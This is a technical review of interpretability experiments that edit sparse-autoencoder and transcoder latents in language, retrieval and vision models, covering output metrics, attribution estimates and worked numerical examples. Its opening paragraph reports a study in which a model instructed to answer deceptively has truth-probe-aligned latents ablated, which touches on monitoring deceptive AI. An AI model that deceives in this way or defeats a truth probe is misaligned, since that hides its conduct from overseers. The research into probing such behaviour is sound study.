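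In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that a larger shift in a probe's score did not always mean more changed answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, ablated groups of latents at layer 20, and measured a truth probe's score and the margin between the logits of "True" and "False". They counted a change in the margin's sign as a flipped answer. Ablating a group of latents that aligned with the probe's direction, but were not among those to which the margin was most sensitive, shifted the probe's score by 24% and flipped 6% of answers. Latents that ranked high on both alignment and sensitivity shifted the score by only 5%, but ablating 16 of them flipped 13% of answers and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating random latents flipped 1%.

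### Readouts at the output

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend computing several output metrics and trust the logit margin most when they disagree. This margin is the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens, so it doesn't change when both logits rise equally. It is also nearly linear in the residual stream, which makes it approximately a sum of contributions from each layer. If the two tokens differ only in the property of interest, as "is" and "are" do, the margin can help show whether an edit shifts the output as the latent's label predicts.

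An edit can shrink the margin between two tokens just by damaging the model, because a damaged model tends towards equal probabilities. The margin also doesn't show whether one token gained or the other lost. Looking at each token's log-probability separately helps with both problems.

The log-probability of a fixed answer works for answers of any length. The experimenter appends the answer y₁y₂…yₙ to the prompt x, and one forward pass gives every term of

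log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Guo and colleagues use the log-probability of the answer, standardised within each task. This also measures the shift in the output, but it is less specific than a margin. An edit that makes every name more likely raises the log-probability of "Mary" as much as one that favours Mary in particular. The log-probability also hardly changes once the answer is nearly certain, even if the answer's logit keeps rising.

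Plain probabilities have these problems and are also sharply non-linear. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. The choice of metric can change a study's conclusions. When *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts, the relative effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 when measured by probability and 1.22 when measured by logit margin.

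KL divergence compares the whole next-token distribution. With P for the unedited distribution and Q for the edited one,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) × ln(P(t) / Q(t))

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. On unrelated prompts, the divergence tests whether other processing stayed as it was. On prompts where the edit is supposed to work, it includes the intended change. It has no sign and does not identify the tokens that changed, so it says little about whether the change fits the label.

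The size of a divergence is also hard to judge without a comparison. Tiwari and colleagues report an average divergence of 0.11 nats after ablating the latents that ranked high on both lists, and conclude that the distribution stayed largely intact. Zhang's limit for unrelated prompts was 0.001 nats, about a hundredth of that average.

### The worked edit in probabilities

The earlier worked example added 5 × (0.6, 0.8) to the activation (3, 1), giving (6, 5). Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens whose logits are the activation's two coordinates, with no final normalisation. Before the edit, the margin between the logits is 3 − 1 = 2, and the first token has probability 0.881. The table also includes a larger dose, an edit in another direction, and a probe whose score is the sum of the two coordinates.

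| Edit | New activation | Distance moved | Probe score | Margin | Probability of first token | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 5 × (0.6, 0.8) | (6, 5) | 5 | 11 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.067 |
| 15 × (0.6, 0.8) | (12, 13) | 15 | 25 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.829 |
| 5 × (0.707, 0.707) | (6.54, 4.54) | 5 | 11.07 | 2 | 0.881 | 0 |

For the original edit, the divergence is

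0.881 × ln(0.881 / 0.731) + 0.119 × ln(0.119 / 0.269) ≈ 0.164 − 0.097 = 0.067

The first token remains the most likely. At dose c the margin is 2 − 0.2c, so the second token becomes the most likely only when c exceeds 10. At lower doses, greedy decoding picks the same token with or without the edit, although the edit still changes the probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against relying on ranks or accuracy when exploring, because these metrics detect only changes that cross a threshold.

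The edit along (0.707, 0.707) moves the activation as far as the original edit, and the probe's score rises by almost the same amount. But the edit adds 3.54 to both logits, so the margin and both probabilities don't change. In a real model, the final normalisation would shrink the longer vector, which would also shrink the margin.

### Attribution

Measuring every latent's effect exactly takes a separate forward pass for each edit. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations that could each need a test on a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model. Attribution estimates the effects instead. The gradient ∇F(h) gives the rate at which a readout F changes with each coordinate of the activation h. For a small edit δ,

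F(h + δ) − F(h) ≈ ∇F(h) · δ

Changing latent i from zᵢ to z′ᵢ makes δ equal to (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ, so its attribution is

(z′ᵢ − zᵢ) × (dᵢ · ∇F(h))

One backward pass from the readout gives the gradients at all layers and positions. The gradient is the same for every latent at a given layer and position, so each further latent needs only a dot product. For patching, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) needs two forward passes and one backward pass, because it must also record the latents' values on the second prompt. A jump in the encoder, such as a JumpReLU threshold, does not disturb the calculation because, as Guo and colleagues explain, the encoder affects only the size of the edit.

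In the worked example, the margin's gradient is (1, −1) and the edit is (3, 4). The attribution is 3 − 4 = −1, which is exact because the margin is linear in the activation. The gradient of the first token's probability p is p(1 − p) × (1, −1), or (0.105, −0.105), so the attribution for p is −0.105. The true change is −0.150, because the probability falls faster as it approaches one half. The attribution for the KL divergence is zero for any edit, because the divergence is at its minimum in the unedited run and its gradient there is zero.

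Integrated gradients reduce this kind of error. The true change is the sum of the local slopes along the whole path from the unedited to the edited activation:

F(h + δ) − F(h) = ∫₀¹ ∇F(h + tδ) · δ dt

In practice, the experimenter sets the activation to several points along the path, runs the model from each, and averages the gradients. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the standard formula. Two points are enough in the worked example. The margin is 1.75 a quarter of the way along the path and 1.25 three quarters of the way along, and the attributions at those points are −0.126 and −0.173. Their average, −0.150, matches the true change to three decimal places.

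Each point lies in the middle of its half of the path. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) notes that the error shrinks with the square of the number of steps for midpoints, but only in proportion to the number of steps for endpoints. Marks and colleagues used ten steps because the one-gradient estimate was too low for some components in the earliest layers. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also uses ten steps, between each latent's value and zero.

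A first-order estimate fails when the slope at the start does not represent the rest of the path. If a readout changes quickly at first and then levels off, the estimate is too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) shows a curve of this shape for one connection, where attribution patching overestimated the effect. The estimate is too small when the curve starts flat, as in Kramár and colleagues' example of an attention head with almost all its weight on one position. The head's gradient is close to zero, although a large enough edit would move its attention to another position.

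They also describe effects that nearly cancel. Suppose an edit changes the margin by +1.0 directly and by −0.9 through later layers, for a total of +0.1. If the first-order estimate of the effect through later layers is −0.99, a 10% error, the estimated total is +0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive a warning sign for such failures. Let f(t) be the readout after a fraction t of the edit. The attribution is f′(0), and the largest part of its error is usually ½f″(0), which depends on how the slope changes along the path. They found that most of this curvature comes from the layers after the edited component, and that the component's own non-linearity does not predict it. Their reliability score compares the two terms:

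R = |f″(0)| / (2 × |f′(0)|)

They suggest checking any estimate with a score above 0.3. For the probability in the worked example, the score is 0.38, and adding ½f″(0) corrects the estimate from −0.105 to −0.145. This correction takes one more backward pass but can overshoot when the edit is large. On one task in Pythia-410M, a small open model, the correction raised the average error from 22% to 47%, and splitting it into five steps reduced the error to 18%.

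Agreement between estimated effects and the effects of real edits has ranged from almost perfect, for latents in GPT-2 Small (Zhang and Wang), to no significant correlation, in the robot model π0.5 (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026)).

### When later latents switch on and off

Measuring an edit's effect with a second autoencoder can make a small change look large. Suppose a TopK autoencoder at the later layer keeps only one latent. Before the edit, latent A has an encoder score of 1.00 and latent B has 0.99, so A is active at 1.00 and B is at zero. The edit changes the scores to 0.98 and 1.00. A drops to zero and B rises to 1.00, although neither score moved by more than 0.02. If their decoder directions are orthogonal unit vectors, the reconstruction moves by √2, or about 1.41. The model's own activation may have hardly moved, in which case a change in the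 reconstruction error offsets nearly all of the change in the reconstruction.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how often this happens. The "margin" in the title is the distance between a latent's encoder score and the cutoff for selection, not the logit margin. Li used five public pairs of TopK autoencoders on adjacent layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Each autoencoder keeps 16 or 32 of its 32,768 latents at each position. At 512 positions in held-out text, Li zeroed each active latent in the earlier layer and recorded the next layer's latents.

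Zeroing a single latent changed which latents were selected in the next layer in 74–89% of cases, depending on the pair of autoencoders. Scaling the latent by 0.9 did so in 19–25%. The strongest unselected latent was typically just below the cutoff, so a small increase in its score was enough for it to be selected. When zeroing changed the selection, the latents that entered or left it accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in activations, on average. Their activations typically changed 6 to 10 times as much as their encoder scores. In a pair of ReLU autoencoders, where a latent's activation rises smoothly from zero, the latents that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the squared change.

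These jumps also affect attribution graphs, which estimate to first order how each latent in one layer affects each latent in the next. The usual graph assumes that the same latents stay selected. Li's alternative adds the estimated changes to all the encoder scores and then applies the TopK rule again. When a latent was zeroed in the Pythia-70M pair for layers 3 and 4, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121 of the size of the true change. For the ReLU pair, the usual graph was already accurate, with an error of 0.075, and the alternative reduced it to 0.022.

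Li then tested whether predicting the latents better also meant predicting the output better. The task was subject–verb agreement, measured by the logit margin between the correct and incorrect verb forms. Li wrote each graph's predicted latents into layer 4, kept the reconstruction error from before the edit, and ran the rest of the model. Over 4,893 edits, the predicted change in the margin was off by an average of 0.146 with the usual graph and 0.285 with the alternative. Predicting no change was off by 0.237.

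The more accurate graph did worse because the latents that switched on or off decode to a larger change than the one that occurred in the model. Across the five pairs, the decoded change was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the whole change in the model's activation. In the real model, a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess, but Li's test held that error fixed. A long list of later latents that switched on or off is therefore poor evidence of a large change in processing. The encoder scores before selection, or the later activations themselves, are better measures of the size of that change.

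## Edits that change how a language model reads its input

Some unfinished sentences have two possible grammatical structures, and the next word depends on which one is right. If editing latents for subjects and objects shifts a model's predictions from one structure to the other, the edit has changed how the model processes the words already in its input. Hanna and Mueller ran this test in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, using output probabilities instead of generated text.

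### Two readings of an unfinished sentence

The words "After the politician signed the bill" can be read in two ways. "The bill" can be what the politician signed, in which case the clause is complete and a comma should follow. It can also be the subject of a new clause, as in "After the politician signed the bill was sent to the archive". This last example is called a garden path sentence because readers tend to assume the first structure and slow down at "was".

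Hanna and Mueller measured the first reading by the probability of a comma and the second by the probability of "was". They checked this measure by changing the verb to "rejected", which needs an object and so allows only the comma, or to "arrived", which cannot take an object and so allows only "was". After the ambiguous "signed", Pythia-70M assigned the comma a higher probability than "was". The comma's lead was larger after "rejected" and almost zero after "arrived".

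They also tested sentences like "The guitarist knew the song", which can end there with a full stop or continue with "was too long". Pythia-70M gave "was" a higher probability than the full stop in these sentences. Reversing the model's preference in both types of sentence therefore means lowering the probability of "was" here and raising it in the other type. An edit that only promoted "was" could not do both.

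To find the latents behind these preferences, they used attribution with integrated gradients on 24 sentences of each type. They kept every latent whose estimated effect on the difference between the two probabilities exceeded 0.1, which gave 65 for the politician sentences and 155 for the guitarist sentences. They labelled all of them by hand because language models had labelled grammatical latents poorly.

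Most of these latents were in the earliest layers and responded to a single word, such as "the". Later layers had latents for subjects, objects and the ends of subordinate clauses. Latents for both readings were active on the ambiguous sentences, so the model also represented the less likely structure.

### Reversing the preferred reading

The edits set groups of latents to fixed values at particular words:

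| Sentence | Edit at the verb | Edit at the final noun | Continuation it should favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| "After the politician signed the bill" | End-of-clause latents to 2.0 | Subject latents to 2.0, object and end-of-clause latents to 0 | "was" |
| "The guitarist knew the song" | Latents for verbs that introduce a clause to 0 | Object latents to 2.0, subject latents to 0 | full stop |

The end-of-clause latents go up at "signed" because the first clause ends there if "the bill" begins a new one. A value of 2.0 is large, about five to seven times the average activation of the reading-specific latents on the unedited sentences.

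Both edits reversed Pythia-70M's preference. Setting the same number of random latents to the same values had no effect. Hanna and Mueller then repeated the edits on 7,952 sentences of the politician type and 7,948 of the guitarist type, from a benchmark that includes the original sentences, and got the same reversals. The effect therefore extends beyond the few sentences they used to find the latents.

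The random latents are a weaker control than they seem, because the edited latents were selected by attribution for their influence on these same two continuations and so were likely to have more effect than random ones. A stricter comparison would use latents with equally large attributions but no grammatical label, such as the detectors for "the".

The experiment also does not separate the edits' direct effect on the output from their effect through later layers. The final noun is the last token, so raising a subject latent there may add directly to the logit for "was". The edit at the verb can affect the prediction only through attention, but it was made together with the others.

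Hanna and Mueller also found evidence linking the latents to sentence structure, not just to two continuations. They trained probes to predict whether the final noun depends on the verb, using the vectors at those two words, and used attribution to find the latents that most influenced the probes. In layers 3 and 4, these included 35–45% of the latents they had found from the output probabilities, when chance would give almost none. This suggests that the edits would also change the probes' predictions, although attribution only estimates that effect.

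In Gemma-2-2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters, the edits used a value of 100 because activations in its autoencoders are much larger. In the politician sentences, "was" became more likely than the comma. In the guitarist sentences, the probability of the full stop rose from 0.000005 to 0.004, while that of "was" fell to 0.000000001. The full stop is now more likely than "was", but more than 99% of the probability is on other tokens. The edit suppressed "was", but these probabilities do not show that the model now treats "the song" as the object of "knew".

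### Questions about the finished sentence

When people misread a garden path sentence, the mistake can persist. After reading "The boy fed the chicken smiled", many people still answer yes to "Did the boy feed the chicken?", although the sentence means that the boy who was fed the chicken smiled. Hanna and Mueller asked whether a language model's answers to such questions depend on the same latents as its next-word predictions.

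They could test this only in Gemma-2-2B, because Pythia-70M gave the same answer to every question. Gemma's accuracy was 83.3% for the guitarist type and 70.9% for the politician type, compared with 50% for guessing. They again used attribution to find latents, this time for the difference between the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and compared these latents with the earlier ones. The overlap, measured as the number of shared latents divided by the number of distinct latents across both sets, was 0% for the guitarist type and 0.2% for the politician type.

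Most of the latents that influenced the answers were unrelated to grammar. Some that promoted "Yes" were active on expressions of agreement such as "Certainly" and "Of course". Raising the subject latents and removing the object latents, or the reverse, barely changed accuracy. In a separate test, ablating the ten latents that most favoured the mistaken reading left accuracy at 83.3% for the guitarist type. For the politician type, accuracy rose from 70.9% to 72.9%, a difference of one question out of 48.

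"Changing how the input is read" can therefore mean changing which structure the next-word prediction reflects, or changing an interpretation that the model can use later to answer a question. The edits did the first at the ambiguous noun but did not noticeably do the second, and the small overlap suggests that the model answers the question by other means. A person who took the bill to be the thing signed would normally use that interpretation both to predict the next word and to answer the question.

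The null result is not conclusive, because the questions follow a finished sentence. By then the model has also received the word that settles the structure, which may outweigh an edit to earlier words. The latents that Hanna and Mueller found also account for only part of the model's preference. They measured this with a faithfulness score:

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit margin between the two continuations. M is the whole model, C is the model with only the selected latents left on, and ∅ is the model with every latent off. A score of 1 would mean that the selected latents reproduce the model's preference. The scores, averaged over sentences, were:

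| Model | Guitarist sentences | Politician sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.20 | 3.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.07 | 0.23 |

These scores are far from 1 even though the earliest layers kept all their latents. The score of 3.48 is probably above 1 because the selection missed many latents that favour the comma. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of latents in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand.

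Low faithfulness weakens the comparison with question answering. At a faithfulness of 0.07, the comparison leaves out most of what produces the original preference, and some of what is missing could also help produce the answers. Low faithfulness does not undermine the reversals, because the edits left all the model's other latents in place.

### Changing what later layers retrieve

An edit can also change how much information a model takes from an earlier word. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied latents that indicate whether a model has facts about a named entity. In Gemma 2 2B, one latent is active on "LeBron James" and another on the made-up player "Wilson Brown".

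They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked the model to complete facts about each. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each latent and entity type, they measured the difference between how often the latent was active on the last token of known names and of unknown names. They scored each latent by its smallest difference across the four types and chose the highest-scoring ones, excluding latents active on more than 2% of ordinary tokens. These latents were therefore chosen by when they are active, whereas the garden path latents were chosen by their effect on the output.

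The main measurements are of attention heads that retrieve facts. In a prompt like "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", early heads gather the film's name at its last token. Later heads then copy facts about the film from there to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Two of these later heads in Gemma 2 2B are L18H5 (layer 18, head 5) and L20H3 (layer 20, head 3). For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, L18H5 promotes the names of his teams, such as "Clippers", and L20H3 promotes "NBA" and "basketball". Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones.

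A head's attention from position i to position j depends on a query vector qᵢ and a key vector kⱼ:

αᵢⱼ ∝ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √n)

where n is the length of the key vector in coordinates. The head computes the key from the activation at position j, so editing a latent at the last token of a name can change how much attention the name receives from later positions.

Ferrando and colleagues added the decoder direction of a known-entity or unknown-entity latent at the last token of a name and recorded the attention to that name. Adding the unknown-entity direction to a known name reduced attention to the name, and adding the known-entity direction to an unknown name increased it. The changes were largest in the heads that retrieve facts.

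They then compared each latent with ten random latents from the same layer, at the same dose, on 100 prompts. For each random latent, they tested whether the entity latent changed the average attention across later heads by significantly more in the expected direction:

| Model | Known-entity latent raised attention more | Unknown-entity latent lowered attention more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 tests | 9 of 10 tests |
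| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 tests | 1 of 10 tests |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 tests | 10 of 10 tests |

The unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 9B gave the weak result. The second-ranked latent in that model passed 9 of 10 tests, so the model has a latent with the expected effect, but ranking latents by activity did not put it first.

This is better evidence than the garden path results that later layers respond to an edit. The readout is a specific step in those layers, the latents were not chosen for their effect on it, and editing random latents had a smaller effect. However, the attention weights don't capture any change to the value vector at the name.

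Ferrando and colleagues also tested the same latents by asking Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity and measuring the logit margin of "Yes" over "No". The unedited model favoured "Yes" even for unknown names. Raising the unknown-entity latent on known names lowered the margin, and raising the known-entity latent on unknown names increased it slightly. These latents therefore affect two uses of the name, whereas the garden path latents hardly affected answers to questions. When the chat version of the model generated answers, raising the unknown-entity latent made it refuse almost every time.

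Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger production model. A group of "can't answer" units is active by default when a user asks a question, and units for known entities suppress it. Raising the known-entity units for the invented name Michael Batkin made the model name a sport for him, but raising the units for unknown names did not make it refuse to name Michael Jordan's sport. Interesting effects generally required edits that were large relative to the units' normal activations, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

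### Swapping an intermediate concept

The Claude experiments used transcoders, which predict a feed-forward step's output from its input, whereas sparse autoencoders reconstruct their own input. Both use a few active units with fixed output directions, and researchers usually call these units features. Lindsey and colleagues used a version with 30 million features, which can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of several layers. They found candidate mechanisms in a simplified model built from the features, then edited the features in Claude itself.

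One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude completes it with "Austin", although the prompt never mentions Texas. The model could have memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, or it could first represent Texas and then find its capital. Attribution suggested it does both.

To test the second route, researchers ran a similar prompt about Oakland and identified the features that represent California. They then reran the Dallas prompt with the Texas features suppressed and the California ones activated. Claude's next word changed to "Sacramento", California's capital, as though the unchanged prompt were about that state.

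Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features that prepare the model to name a capital largely unaffected. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened those capital-naming features instead, with little effect on the Texas features. These selective effects would be expected if the model works in two steps, and they support the claim that the edits leave unrelated processing unchanged, at least for these groups of features.

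However, some of the agreement between the edits and the predicted mechanism is automatic. To edit features that span several layers, Lindsey and colleagues fix all the features up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer have to match the prediction. For this reason, they regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. They also report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose successful cases to present, so the Dallas result shows that such a swap can work but doesn't establish how often it does.

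The swap was also easier between similar concepts. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state required stronger edits, perhaps because the model's later steps normally take a state as input.

### Separating direct effects in larger open models

The California features could have contributed to "Sacramento" by raising its logit directly. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) also used transcoder features to test that kind of explanation, in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

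The prompts included "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should predict "an" next because the description fits an accountant, so it has to work out the noun before predicting the article. The 14-billion-parameter model predicted "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, and the two smallest models always predicted "a".

For each prompt, Hanna and Ameisen identified features at the last token that represented the expected noun. When the model had predicted the correct article, they set these features to zero. When it had not, they multiplied the features' activations by five. Removing the features lowered the probability of "an", and amplifying them raised it substantially, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither edit had much effect when the correct article was "a". The model may already favour "a" because it is more common, so its prediction may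 depend less on the noun.

Random features were again the control. Removing them occasionally hurt performance, but amplifying them did not improve it, so the corrected mistakes are stronger evidence than the drops in performance.

They then repeated the edits with all the other features frozen, so the edited features could affect the output directly but not by activating later features. The effects became much weaker, and amplifying the features now hurt the prediction as often as it helped. The noun features therefore work mainly by activating others, such as features that promote "an".

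That separation, which the garden path experiment lacks, supports the claim that the edits change what later layers compute. However, the noun features represent what the model has inferred from a description rather than how it has resolved an ambiguity in the words.

### Grammar in larger models

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for grammatical latents in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, a model trained to support 23 languages. They trained autoencoders on a middle layer of each model, and they trained probes for concepts such as number, gender and tense. For each concept and language, they used attribution to find the 32 latents that most influenced the probe.

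Up to half of these latents were the same across languages. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Ablating every latent shared by at least two languages in Llama-3-8B lowered average probe accuracy to 61%. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 64%, so a small group of latents accounted for most of the effect.

Brinkmann and colleagues applied the probes to the edited layer and had also used them to help choose the latents, so the drop in probe accuracy is little evidence of any effect on later layers. They then tested the latents on a translation task. Clamping them changed the model's behaviour, which is better evidence that the model uses them.

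The edits may affect more than one concept, though. Latents for singular number and masculine gender overlapped by 40.6%, compared with an average of 13.9% across all pairs of concepts, so an edit meant to change number could also change gender. This overlap is partly because many languages express both in a single word form, such as the French "il".

Editing the latents of standard autoencoders also had essentially no effect on a task that depends on a longer context. *Priors in Time* (2025) tested whether edits could change a model's estimate of its current position on a graph, which the model had to infer from the prompt. A method designed to separate new information from what is predictable from earlier tokens succeeded for four of the nine positions. The estimate may depend on information spread over many tokens, which an autoencoder trained on one token's activation at a time may not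 capture in a single latent.

### When an edit works for the wrong reason

An edit can also succeed even if the model never uses the property that the edit targets. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this for methods that search for a direction to patch between prompts. The search can combine a direction that distinguishes the prompts with an unrelated direction that controls the output.

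They imagine a model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, but that no later layer reads. Suppose its activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the second controls the verb, with −0.5 for singular and 0.5 for plural. "The man next to the counter" then has the activation (−1, −0.5), and "The woman next to the counter" has (1, −0.5). Patching from the second prompt into the first along the direction (0.707, 0.707) gives

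h′ = (−1, −0.5) + 1.414 × (0.707, 0.707) ≈ (−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)

The second coordinate is now plural, so the model predicts "are", although both original prompts were singular. A reader could wrongly conclude from this experiment that the subject's gender determines the verb's number. Sutter and colleagues found such directions in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

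They did not test autoencoder latents. A latent also has separate vectors for reading and writing, so it could in principle have the same fault, but training makes this less likely because a latent that added a direction missing from the original activation would make the reconstruction worse.

Ablating a latent where it is naturally active is a useful check because, if the reconstruction is accurate, it removes something that was already in the activation. Raising a latent may add something that was not there. Hanna and Ameisen tested ablation separately, and it lowered the probability of "an" as expected. The garden path edits switched some latents off and raised others at the same time, so we cannot tell from the reversals how much of the original preference came from the latents that were already active.

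## Edits in models whose output is not text

Some neural networks do not output text. An embedding model outputs a vector, a search system ranks documents, an image classifier assigns a class, and a robot policy outputs a movement. Because these systems do not sample words, randomness in sampling cannot hide an edit's effect, and researchers cannot mistake a change in writing style for a change in processing.

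Edits in models whose output is not text differ in how much computation comes between the edit and the output. An edited embedding is already the output. An edit just before a classifier's last layer passes through a single matrix, while an edit early in a robot policy passes through many layers. An experiment can test whether the model processes its input differently only if some computation follows the edit.

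### Search by embedding

An embedding model turns a whole query or document into one vector. A search system then ranks documents by how well their vectors match the query's. If q is the query's vector and x a document's, the score is typically the dot product q · x. Adding c·d to the query, where d is a latent's decoder direction, gives

(q + c·d) · x = q · x + c(d · x)

Adding c times d to the query vector q changes each document's score by c times the document's dot product with d, so documents whose vectors point along d gain the most. Suppose document A scores 0.80 and document B scores 0.78, and their dot products with d are 0.1 and 0.3. B overtakes A once c exceeds 0.1. Rescaling the edited query to its old length would multiply every score by the same number, so the ranking would not change. Editing a document instead of the query changes only that document's score, by c(q · d).

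Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024) ran an early test of such edits in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*. They trained TopK autoencoders on embeddings of 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a standard search dataset. Their training loss also penalised changes in how well queries matched their relevant documents. They scored searches by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document. The original embeddings scored 0.361, and reconstructions from 128 active latents scored 0.346.

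One experiment amplified each query's most active latent in the documents already known to be relevant. The mean reciprocal rank rose with the amount of amplification until it reached 1.0, meaning a relevant document came first for every query. This score is weak evidence about the latents because the experiment edited only the relevant documents. With dot-product scoring, a large enough shift along any direction that points partly towards the query would rank those documents above all the others.

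Editing the query is a harder test because the edit changes every document's score, and the relevant ones have to gain more than the rest. Kang and colleagues amplified the latent that was most active in the relevant documents. Moderate edits improved the ranking, but it got worse once the edit was about twice the typical latent value. Choosing the latent required knowing the relevant documents, so the result does not show that someone could pick the right latent for a new query.

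The labels mattered more in a test on the question "What is the primary focus of a university education?" Raising a latent labelled with words such as "employment" and "salary" increased the number of job-related documents in the top five from two to three. Raising one for growth and learning increased the number of matching documents from three to five. Kang and colleagues call the relationship between latents and search results correlational and warn that an edit may not always have the desired effect. The edits did cause these rankings to change, but a few examples are not enough to establish that a latent's label reliably predicts the change.

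A more recent study has the same limitation. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 12,288 latents, 32 active at a time, on E5-large embeddings of about 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences. Their main example is the query "The updated safety guidelines applied only to heavy machinery operators." Setting a latent labelled "Industrial Safety" to zero moved the original top result, a sentence about safety in maintenance work, down to ninth place, while sentences about changes to rules and permits moved up.

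The label predicts this change, but the edit may not be its only cause. Shin and Kim search with the decoded vector without adding back the reconstruction error, which is about 7% of the variance. If the original ranking used the unedited embedding, some of the reordering could come from the missing error. Labels can also be too narrow. One of Shin and Kim's latents is active on the football club Ajax, a warship called Ajax and the hero of the Trojan War, so zeroing it to remove the football club would also affect the other two.

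### Image classifiers and image encoders

An image classifier's last layer computes a score wᵢ · x + bᵢ for each class i, where x is the previous layer's output vector. Adding a vector d, scaled by c, to x changes that score by c(wᵢ · d), which anyone can calculate without running the model.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, edited the input to the last layer of a ResNet-18 that sorted photographs into ten classes. The autoencoder decomposed this input, a vector of 512 numbers, into latents. For each class, Flovik picked the latent with the largest average activation on images of that class. Subtracting the decoder direction of the "church" latent reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and left the other classes largely unaffected.

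The main method in *SALVE* makes a permanent edit to the classifier's weights. To suppress a latent, it changes each weight to

w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ × max(0, 1 − α|dⱼ|)

where dⱼ is coordinate j of the latent's decoder direction and α is the dose. The results were similar. On a photograph containing both a church and a golf ball, suppressing the church latent changed the prediction from "church" to "golf ball". This edit is less specific than subtracting the decoder direction, however. It weakens every coordinate that the latent writes to, including the contributions of other latents to those coordinates.

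Another latent was active on church towers and on old petrol pumps shaped like columns. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly changed it on churches, probably because the classifier can also recognise churches by features such as steeples and stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, which was unexpected given the latent's label. With 100 classes instead of ten, latents were more often shared between classes and the off-target effects were larger.

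In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues tested a classifier with more computation between the edit and the output. They trained it on a language model's activations to tell biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The researchers used attribution to find the latents that influenced the classifier, judged by hand which of them concerned gender, and ablated those. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier then identified the profession much better and relied much less on gender.

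These edits are stronger evidence than the drop in accuracy on churches because they corrected a mistake. Many were also in earlier layers than the activations the classifier used, so their effects had to pass through part of the language model.

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) studied the visible effects of editing latents in vision transformers. These models cut an image into patches and process one vector per patch, plus one for a summary token that represents the whole image. The researchers scaled a latent on the patches where it was most active, kept the reconstruction error, and ran the last layer. A separately trained decoder turned the patch vectors back into an image. Raising one latent made a bird's tail feathers whiter. The photographs that most activated this latent could also have suggested that it represented the tail's position or birds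 in flight.

Gu and colleagues checked the edits by feeding the new images back into the encoder and measuring the target latent again. The latent had moved in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases, compared with about half expected from random changes. This test is demanding because the change has to persist after being decoded into an image and encoded again, so a failure could come from the decoder rather than the edit.

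Edits aimed at latents of the summary token did better, at 87.0%. The decoder cannot use the summary token, so Gu and colleagues used attribution to find the patch latents that most influenced the target, then moved the patches along a weighted sum of those latents' decoder directions. For comparison, they moved the same patches the same distance along the gradient. The gradient edits ruined the image once they exceeded about 1% of the total length of the patch vectors, while edits along the weighted sum still worked at larger sizes. When the sum included more than 32 patch latents, these edits also changed the target more, relative to other latents, than the gradient edits did.

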